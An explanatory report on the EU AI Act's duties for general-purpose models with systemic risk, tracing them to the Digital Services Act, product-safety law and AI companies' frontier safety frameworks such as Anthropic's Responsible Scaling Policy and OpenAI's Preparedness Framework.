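# Frontier safety frameworks and the Digital Services Act as sources of the EU's general-purpose AI obligations

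## What does the EU require of the most capable AI models, and where might those duties come from?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that screens job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models underneath such products. A company trains a model once, then builds it into many of its own services or lets other firms build it into theirs. The chapter's heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. The companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market, which the Act calls providers, have had these duties since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect them.

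The duties are short and general, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 contains most of the practical detail. The legal structure closely resembles the regime the EU set up for very large online platforms in 2022, and much of the Code's content is similar to the safety policies AI developers began writing in 2023. These similarities alone do not show whether the duties came from those two sources.

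### Which models carry the duties

In the official definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many kinds of downstream system. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has supplied a rule of thumb. A client note from the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, gives it as more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) of training and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video.

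Two further definitions distinguish the most capable models from other general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as those models improve, and on a strict reading only the most advanced models meet it. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

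Article 51 turns these definitions into a classification. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, part of the non-profit's annotated copy of the Act, a model can enter the class in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, as shown by technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Because neither route is quick, a model is presumed under Article 51(2) to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the AI Office's figure for a general-purpose model.

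The preamble explains that legislators count computation because it is "one of the relevant approximations" for capability (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 111*). They concede that people may understand the full range of a model's abilities only after its release. The count covers all computation meant to strengthen the model before deployment, including generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. The recital also calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission do so. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a provider whose model meets the criteria can still challenge the presumption by arguing to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

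### The four duties

Article 55(1) sets out the special duties in about 120 words. In the wording on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
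- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for its physical infrastructure.

The Act defines "serious incident" more concretely than the other terms in this list. Article 3(49) covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to incidents involving an AI *system*, although Article 55 is about models.

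These duties are in addition to those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two, unless the model is classed as having systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission.

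### Why the article needs a code

A company could read Article 55(1) closely and still not know how dangerous a capability must be before it matters, or how much testing is enough. In a commentary on the Code, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) cites the second duty as an example: providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, "but it is unclear what that means in practice".

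The Act leaves this problem to codes of practice. *Article 56*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes that cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the type and nature of the systemic risks and the procedures for assessing them. The Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part, and civil society, industry and academia may support the work. Legislators wanted a code by 2 May 2025. If none was ready by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself, which gave companies that disliked Commission rules a reason to help with the Code. The Code was published on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

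The Code has three chapters, and only the one on safety and security concerns systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, one working group handled transparency and copyright, while three others handled safety and security. The title page of the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists three chairs: Matthias Samwald; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. It also lists six vice-chairs: Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. Their text consists of numbered Commitments, which providers carry out through more detailed Measures.

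Signing the Code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) appears. Following the standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as showing compliance, but only for the duties the standard covers. CSET described signing the Code as carrying this presumption, which overstates the benefit. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

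The drafters also read the Act this way. Their first objective is for the Code to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence". EU legislators have since largely settled the question. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Code is thus a recognised way for a provider to argue that it complies, but the Commission may still disagree. Following the Code still has a practical advantage, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to demonstrating compliance on that subject.

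### Dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025 under Article 113(b), with special rules for models already on the market by then. For the first year, the duties bound providers but the Commission could not punish a breach. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, noted that the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

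The AI Office spent the year in between holding what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, most of which had signed the Code. It moved to formal supervision soon afterwards, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Digital Omnibus arrived on 27 July 2026, a few days before the enforcement powers. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay the duties on models. Articles 51 to 55 and the start date in Article 113(b) remain as legislators adopted them in 2024. The Omnibus replaced only one paragraph in Chapter V, Article 56(6), which had allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. CSET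 had expected the Commission to do this. The new version removes that power, and the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code of practice, although the amendment removed the procedure for formal approval. Recital 41 of the Omnibus indicates that this means providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), apparently in error for 55(2).

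### Two possible sources

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Providers of very large platforms and search engines have extra duties, which the Commission enforces. They must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services and submit to audits. Chapter V of the AI Act has the same broad outline, with a general regime, a threshold, and extra duties about "systemic risk" under the Commission's supervision.

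The other possible source is the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and other developers followed with similar policies. A company typically names a few catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. The Code asks each signatory for a comparable document, called a Safety and Security Framework.

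According to the two-source claim, the DSA supplied the legal form of the obligations, and the companies supplied much of the content that the Code puts into that form. This claim is specific enough to test against several kinds of evidence.

An explicit reference is the most direct evidence of where a duty came from, provided that it concerns borrowing, and many references do not. Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus names the DSA's articles on risk assessment, mitigation and audit, and makes them the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems embedded in very large platforms. This shows legislators coordinating two laws in 2026, but it is poor evidence of where they found the idea for Article 55 some years earlier. The Code's citations have a similar limit. Under the heading of Commitment 1, which requires the Framework, the drafters cite Articles 55(1) and 56(5) and three recitals of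 the AI Act. Those citations give the legal authority for the requirement, but Article 55 mentions no such document, so the idea of one must have come from somewhere else.

Dates can rule out a possible source, but they cannot prove influence. The DSA preceded the AI Act by two years, so the Act's drafters had ample time to borrow from it. The first company frameworks appeared only in the last months of the negotiations on the Act, which makes them a more plausible source for the Code than for Article 55. Company frameworks revised after July 2025 are not reliable evidence of what shaped the Code, because they may resemble it as a result of developers complying with it.

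Article 56 opened the drafting to companies that had written frameworks, and it required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account. Participants therefore had the opportunity to bring in ideas from those frameworks or other work. Showing that they did so would require evidence of drafts that changed after a company commented, or of a drafter who had earlier worked on the same idea elsewhere.

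Distinctive features are another kind of evidence, and they are most useful where drafters cited no source. Scholars who reconstruct a manuscript's family tree learn little from two copies that agree on the correct word, since both scribes may have got it right, but they learn far more from a shared mistake. Similarly, a legal provision is stronger evidence of borrowing when drafters were less likely to have come up with it independently. The duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is weak evidence because it appears in rules for banks and chemical plants as well as in the DSA, and drafters facing any hazard could arrive at it on their own. The Code's demand that companies estimate when their future models will reach a higher tier of risk is much more unusual. A match in a company framework would therefore be stronger evidence, especially if the DSA and ordinary product law had nothing like it.

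Resemblance alone is therefore weak evidence that one document borrowed from another. Both may have drawn on a common source, or their drafters may have reached the same ideas independently, and a loose enough description can make any two documents look alike. Differences also need careful interpretation. CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", but this is weak evidence against a corporate origin, because drafters can adopt a company's format and demand more rigour within it.

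Part of Article 55 plainly comes from EU product-safety law rather than from the DSA or any AI developer. Its second paragraph gives providers that comply with a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity, a long-standing device in product-safety law.

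## What did the Digital Services Act contribute?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) required the first very large platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks by the end of August 2023. A few weeks later, negotiators on the AI Act began discussing a separate tier for the most capable models.

### How the DSA supervises the largest platforms

Platforms and search engines publish their user numbers every six months, and under Article 33 the Commission designates any service that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025), the Act uses this measure because harm on a platform grows with the number of people who interact there. A technically simple service can therefore pose a systemic risk if its audience is large enough.

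Under Article 34, the provider of a designated service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment covers both the design of the service, including its recommender algorithms, and how people use it. The provider must consider four broad categories of risk, including illegal content and harm to elections. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation. It lists eleven possible kinds of measure, such as changing an interface or adapting an algorithm, and leaves the choice to the provider.

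Because a company that assesses itself has a reason to find little wrong, Article 37 requires it to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the auditor adds recommendations, and the company has one month to report how it is carrying them out or why it will not.

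Article 40 also gives researchers vetted by a national regulator access to a company's internal data for studying systemic risks. Article 41 requires a compliance department that is independent of the company's operations. Its head reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. Article 42 requires the company to publish the audit report, the risk assessment and an account of its mitigation measures within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential passages.

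Under Article 45, the Commission encourages companies to draw up voluntary codes of conduct, and can invite several large platforms to take part when they share a significant systemic risk. Joining a code is one of the mitigation measures in Article 35, and auditors check whether companies have kept the commitments they made under it. Articles 67 to 74 also allow the Commission to demand information, inspect premises, order interim measures, accept binding commitments and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

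### What the AI Act kept, changed and left out

| Digital Services Act | AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission designates services with 45 million monthly EU users (Art. 33) | A provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion for high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, and may contest the classification. The Commission can also designate models using Annex XIII, whose criteria include business users and end-users (Arts. 51, 52) | Altered: capability replaces reach as the main test |
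| Yearly self-assessment of systemic risks (Art. 34) | Self-assessment of systemic risks (Art. 55) | Carried over without a yearly deadline |
| Mitigation, with a list of possible measures (Art. 35) | Mitigation (Art. 55) | Carried over without the list |
| Yearly independent audit (Art. 37) | None | Left out |
| Data access for vetted researchers (Art. 40) | None. A scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information (Art. 91) | Left out |
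| Independent compliance function (Art. 41) | None | Left out |
| Published risk assessments and audit reports (Art. 42) | None | Left out |
| Voluntary codes of conduct (Art. 45) | Voluntary codes of practice (Art. 56) | Carried over, with a larger role |
| Information requests and inspections (Arts. 67, 69) | Information requests and evaluations of the model (Arts. 91, 92) | Altered: access to the model replaces access to premises |
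| Interim measures, binding commitments, non-compliance decisions (Arts. 70, 71, 73) | Corrective measures up to withdrawal or recall, binding commitments (Art. 93) | Altered |
| Fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Art. 74) | Fines up to 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher (Art. 101) | Carried over at a lower level |

The biggest difference between the two laws is that the AI Act does not require an independent audit, while the Digital Services Act requires one every year for every very large platform. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider evaluates its own model and can do the required adversarial testing in-house. The Commission can appoint independent experts under Article 92, but only when the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk.

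The AI Act also gives the public less information than the Digital Services Act does. Anyone can read a large platform's assessment of its effect on elections and the auditor's opinion of that assessment. Model providers must give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, but the AI Act does not require them to publish a risk assessment. The Code of Practice later added a conditional commitment to publish summaries, which binds only its signatories.

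The AI Act did carry over one public element of the Digital Services Act, a published list. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* cites a document, seen by Reuters in December 2023, under which the Commission would keep a list of models "deemed to pose a 'systemic risk'". The final Article 52 requires the Commission to publish such a list, as it does for very large platforms, but the list names the models without describing their risks.

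### How the rules on models entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems according to their intended use and contained no duties for general-purpose models. It mentioned pre-trained models only in a recital, among the components whose suppliers should cooperate with the makers of finished systems (Kutterer, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

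Member states then changed course several times. The Slovenian presidency of the Council explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, and the French presidency brought it back under some of the rules for high-risk systems. The position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, left the details to later legislation. It also let providers avoid the rules altogether by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

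The European Parliament was slower and so had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 added Article 28b, which first brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. The article's duties applied to every foundation model, whatever its risk category, and no threshold singled out the most capable models. Developers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democratic government. They also had to involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. Parliament had therefore written a duty to assess and mitigate risks before the negotiators discussed tiers.

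Tiers for foundation models entered the negotiations in October 2023. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) relays a press report that the Commission orally suggested a two-tier compromise at the talks of 2 and 3 October. All foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and an upper tier might also face evaluation or third-party audits. The same month, Gulf News carried a report that likened the plan to the DSA's tiers. The reporter relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks but did not attribute the comparison to them, so it is weak evidence of what the negotiators had in mind.

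Firmer evidence comes from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a preparatory note that the Spanish presidency sent to member states on 17 October. The presidency proposed documentation duties for all foundation models. Developers of "very capable" models, which it suggested identifying by training compute, would also need a system for assessing and mitigating risks, including systemic ones. Outside experts called "red-testers" would regularly probe these models for weaknesses, and compliance would be checked regularly through independent auditors. A third tier covered finished AI systems with a large audience, provisionally set at 45 million registered end users or 10,000 registered business users.

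In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (24 October 2023), the European AI Forum and three companies, including the German developer Aleph Alpha, rejected the compute threshold because they saw no link between computation and risk. Their counterproposal still retained external testing and independent auditors for developers that do not publish their models, so at least part of the industry could accept an audit.

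France, Germany and Italy went further on 18 November. They wanted a code of conduct, rather than the law itself, to govern foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reports that they called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and contrasted it with "untested norms". The Commission circulated a compromise the next day.

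On 28 November the presidency sent out a full legal draft in a second Council of the EU note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft already contained most of what became Chapter V, including the category of models with systemic risk, the presumption based on compute and the codes of practice. The presidency assured member states that it contained "only very limited obligations".

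Earlier in November, the presidency still planned for the Commission to audit models itself or delegate the work to independent auditors or vetted testers, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*. By 28 November, it had dropped the regular outside audit and kept only the power to evaluate a model in particular circumstances. It gave no reason for the change. The timing suggests a concession to the three governments, but they reportedly objected to binding rules in general.

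Even the October version differed from the DSA's audit, because the AI Office would have organised the checks, whereas under the DSA a platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The negotiators therefore dropped an arrangement that was stricter than the DSA's, at least on the auditor's independence from the company.

User numbers, the DSA's only threshold, became a secondary consideration over the same weeks. In October they defined a separate tier. The November draft set two thresholds for the systemic-risk class, 10,000 business users and 10^26 floating-point operations of training. In the political deal of 8 December, negotiators lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and moved user numbers to Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria that the Commission considers when it designates a model itself. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is still presumed to have a high impact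 on the internal market, but the criterion on end-users has no figure.

### How closely the drafters followed the DSA

The negotiators did name the DSA as a model, but only for particular elements. In the Council of the EU's October note, the presidency wanted the AI Office to vet outside red-testers, an arrangement "building on the model of 'trusted-flaggers' under the DSA". Trusted flaggers are officially approved organisations that report illegal content, and platforms must give their reports priority. The presidency also cited the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission body that helps enforce the DSA, as an example of how to set up the AI Office. The vetted testers were gone by the November draft, but the AI Office remained.

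For the rest of the regime, the best evidence of the DSA's influence is the wording, which is sometimes very close. The article on codes in the Council of the EU's November draft follows Article 45 of the DSA almost clause by clause. In both texts the Commission aims to ensure that codes "clearly set out their specific objectives" and take account of "the needs and interests of all interested parties". Both require regular reports measured against key performance indicators, and both adjust those indicators to "differences in size and capacity between different participants". The drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at all of these phrases independently, in the same order.

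The wording of the enforcement chapter also matches the DSA's. The DSA's section on large platforms is headed "Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring in respect of providers of" such services, according to the contents table in VdA's *Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide. The November draft uses the same heading, with general-purpose AI models in place of platforms. Both laws give the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the relevant duties. Hacker and colleagues quote the DSA as requiring a risk assessment proportionate to the risks, "taking into consideration their severity and probability", and the AI Act's article on codes has nearly the same phrase. The drafters could easily draw on this language because the same Commission department, DG CONNECT, handles both laws.

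They also used the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law for "gatekeeper" platforms. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These are the two figures from the October note, and the DSA contains only the first. A company that disagrees with its DSA designation has little choice but to go to court, as Amazon and Zalando did. Kutterer notes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that a model provider's right to contest its classification instead resembles the Digital Markets Act's rebuttal procedure.

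The way a model enters the systemic-risk class owes more to the Digital Markets Act than to the DSA. The Digital Markets Act and the November draft both let a company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally, although it meets" the criteria, it should escape the heavier regime. Both texts also require the company to notify the Commission, whereas a platform under the DSA only publishes its user numbers.

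Some enforcement provisions originated before the DSA. The Commission's power to make a company's commitments binding exists in the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, and both adapted it from the EU's 2003 regulation on competition procedure. The AI Act's article on fines sets out what the Commission is to consider in fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", although it gives the Commission no power to impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. The DSA, the Digital Markets Act and the competition regulation all provide for such payments. The wording strongly suggests that someone adapted an existing text, but it does not show which one.

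A model provider can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its legal duties. Codes under the DSA do not have this use, and a platform joins one as one way of mitigating a risk. Kutterer finds the same use of codes in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The drafters seem to have combined the DSA's procedure for writing a code with a legal effect from outside the DSA.

Kutterer concludes that the provisions on models broadly follow the DSA's approach, with general duties for all and heavier ones for the largest or most capable. This is well supported for the tiers, the codes and the Commission's supervision, but less so for the central duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. No negotiator is on record as having taken that duty from the DSA, and Parliament had already asked for something similar. The link for that duty is an inference from the structure and from the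 term "systemic risk", which the DSA had used for the same kind of duty a year earlier.

### Product-safety law as a rival source

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, and much of Chapter V resembles the EU's rules for lifts and medical devices. The chapter's duties attach to "placing on the market", when a company first supplies a product in the EU, whereas a platform's duties under the DSA attach to a running service. EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, which it defines by death or serious harm to health, much as the AI Act does. Harmonised standards with a presumption of conformity also come from product-safety law, as does the Commission's power to order a provider to withdraw or recall a model.

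The DSA has no equivalent of these provisions. Its article on standards offers companies no presumption of conformity, and it has no general duty to report serious incidents. For model providers' procedural rights, the AI Act also refers to product law rather than the DSA. Article 94 gives providers the rights in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, under which authorities check products on sale.

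Product-safety law therefore explains much of Chapter V that the DSA cannot, but this doesn't show that the drafters chose it as the template for models. They were adding a chapter to a law that already used product-safety terms and already treated providers of AI systems as the counterpart of manufacturers, so some of the vocabulary probably came from the rest of the law. Post-market monitoring, for instance, has its own article in the Act, but that article covers high-risk AI systems, and model providers have only the narrower duty to track and report serious incidents.

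The drafters also needed a way to regulate models with no single intended purpose, which product-safety law did not provide. Product-safety law tests whether a product is safe for its intended purpose. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that a foundation model has countless possible purposes, many of them unforeseen in development, and concludes that the product-safety approach "cannot be applied to foundation models". This goes too far as a description of the final law, since Chapter V includes several product-safety instruments, but it explains why those instruments were not enough. A social network has no single intended purpose either, and the DSA handles this by focusing on the effects of the whole service on society. That approach transfers to a general-purpose model more easily than a safety test for a particular use.

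The two traditions also differ in enforcement. National authorities normally police product safety, and the AI Act kept that arrangement for most AI systems. In the October note, the presidency argued that expertise should be concentrated at EU level because models were so complex. This practical concern might have led to central enforcement even without the DSA. Given the shared chapter heading and the wording of the Commission's powers, the drafters probably still used the DSA once they had decided to centralise.

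The DSA requires a yearly audit, and product-safety law requires an independent body to assess many of the more dangerous products before sale. Chapter V draws on both laws but has neither requirement, so they don't explain why it lacks an outside check.

### Models built into very large platforms

A search engine with a built-in chatbot can fall under both the DSA and the AI Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a model is part of a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to it, and the provider is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models". This text first appeared in the November draft, under a heading about the "interplay with DSA".

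Suppose a company uses one model in its search engine and also sells other firms access to it. The DSA assessment covers the search engine, including how its chatbot might spread false claims about an election. It does not cover what the other firms do with the model, and the recital applies only "to the extent that" the model is embedded in the platform. The presumption would also have little effect on the duty to protect the model against theft, because the DSA's systemic-risk rules contain no corresponding duty.

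Kutterer also points out that the recital appears to presuppose that the platform developed the model itself, although the platform may have bought it from another company. The recital also presupposes that the model has high-impact capabilities, although smaller models outside the AI Act's systemic-risk tier can equally create the risks that the DSA addresses. The uncertainty was already apparent on 15 December 2023, a week after the political deal, when Christel Schaldemose, who had led Parliament's work on the DSA, asked the Commission whether the DSA regulates AI systems that platforms use as a service.

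A recital guides interpretation but cannot create a legal presumption on its own, and no article of the AI Act contains this presumption. The recital coordinates the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, as does the later recital on platforms in the Digital Omnibus, but neither shows where the duty in Article 55 came from.

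## How do AI developers' own safety frameworks work?

AI developers organised their safety frameworks around capability thresholds, the points at which a risk calls for a particular response. The DSA requires platforms to find and reduce systemic risks, but it sets no such thresholds.

### The conditional logic

A developer starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it without anyone intending it. The developer then works out what a model would have to be able to do for this to happen, and sets that ability as the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, defines a threshold as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths.

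Developers then test their models, repeating the tests as the models improve. They promise two kinds of safeguard for any model that reaches a threshold. Security measures stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware could use to run the model. Deployment measures, such as filters on the model's answers, stop users from exploiting the dangerous ability. A developer that does not have these safeguards ready must delay the model's release or, at higher thresholds, may have to stop training it, because thieves could steal the model even before its release.

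People who disagree about the future can still agree on an if-then promise. A researcher who expects dangerous models next year and one who expects them in twenty years can both accept that strong security should be in place by the time such models arrive. The promise also requires little of a developer while its models are harmless, which probably made it easier for companies to make.

Safety frameworks depend on the quality of their tests. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers prompted it badly. Developers therefore try to draw out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation, but they do not always succeed. In the public log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests in the first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought it unlikely that it had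 badly underestimated its models, though this was its own assessment of its own tests.

### A biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Suppose someone with a science degree and no experience of weapons wants to make a dangerous pathogen that specialists already know how to make. Published papers contain much of the theory, but this person lacks practical guidance on obtaining materials and fixing experiments that go wrong. A capable model might supply that guidance.

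Anthropic uses this scenario as a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches the threshold when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. An earlier version had nearly the same threshold, called CBRN-3, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

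Developers can't directly test whether a model would help novices build a weapon, since that would mean letting them build one, so they use substitutes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes three that Anthropic used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In "uplift trials", Anthropic studied how much access to the model helped novices. The company also measured how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered the questions in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark for biology research.

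Results tend to approach a threshold gradually. According to METR, OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models as a medium risk because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. The company was more worried about novices. Before adding safeguards to a later system, deep research, it judged the system to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" do the same. That is very close to OpenAI's High threshold, at which it must have safeguards ready before release.

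In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. The company had not shown that the model had reached it, but it reasoned that uncertainty near a threshold should count against release without those safeguards.

Anthropic had described its plans for these safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 protections, in October 2024. Other AI models, called classifiers, would check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Slower, more thorough monitoring would look for what the classifiers had missed. Staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. Vetted users with a legitimate need could get looser limits. To protect the model's weights, the company planned to require several people to authorise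 access to them.

The 2026 policy keeps these protections as a minimum. It also says they should enable a developer to make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. After testing, someone therefore has to decide whether the developer's argument is good enough.

Anthropic's second, higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists worldwide who could design such a weapon. Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. At this threshold, it recommends safeguards that could withstand well-funded and well-staffed attackers.

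### From one evaluator's idea to three company policies

METR says it introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. It promoted the phrase "responsible scaling", meaning that a developer should build more capable models only as fast as its safeguards improve. METR is describing its own role, but the dates fit. The idea behind the companies' frameworks therefore came at least partly from outside the companies.

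Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards, drawing on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

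OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Its central idea was to make "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". OpenAI would rate each model in several categories of catastrophic risk, both with and without safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

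OpenAI published its framework ten days after the political deal on the AI Act, so only Anthropic's policy was public while the duties that became Article 55 were being negotiated. All three frameworks were public by the time work on the Code began.

### How the three differ

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | One AI Safety Level for the whole model | Four grades, from low to critical, in each risk category | One or more "critical capability levels" in each domain |
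| Tests | At every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | At every twofold increase in effective compute | At every sixfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Decision-makers | Management, with a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; the board could overrule it | None named |

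The first two designs lead to different results when a model is dangerous in only one respect. Under Anthropic's original scheme, a single dangerous ability could move the whole model up a level. OpenAI graded each category separately. It could release a model only if every grade was medium or lower after safeguards, and keep developing it only if every grade was high or lower. Google DeepMind's levels worked more like separate alarms, each with its own response.

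OpenAI later simplified its scheme to two thresholds, High and Critical, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A High model can significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

"Effective compute" combines the computation used in training with improvements in the algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. All three companies tied their tests to this measure because they expected dangerous abilities to appear as it rose.

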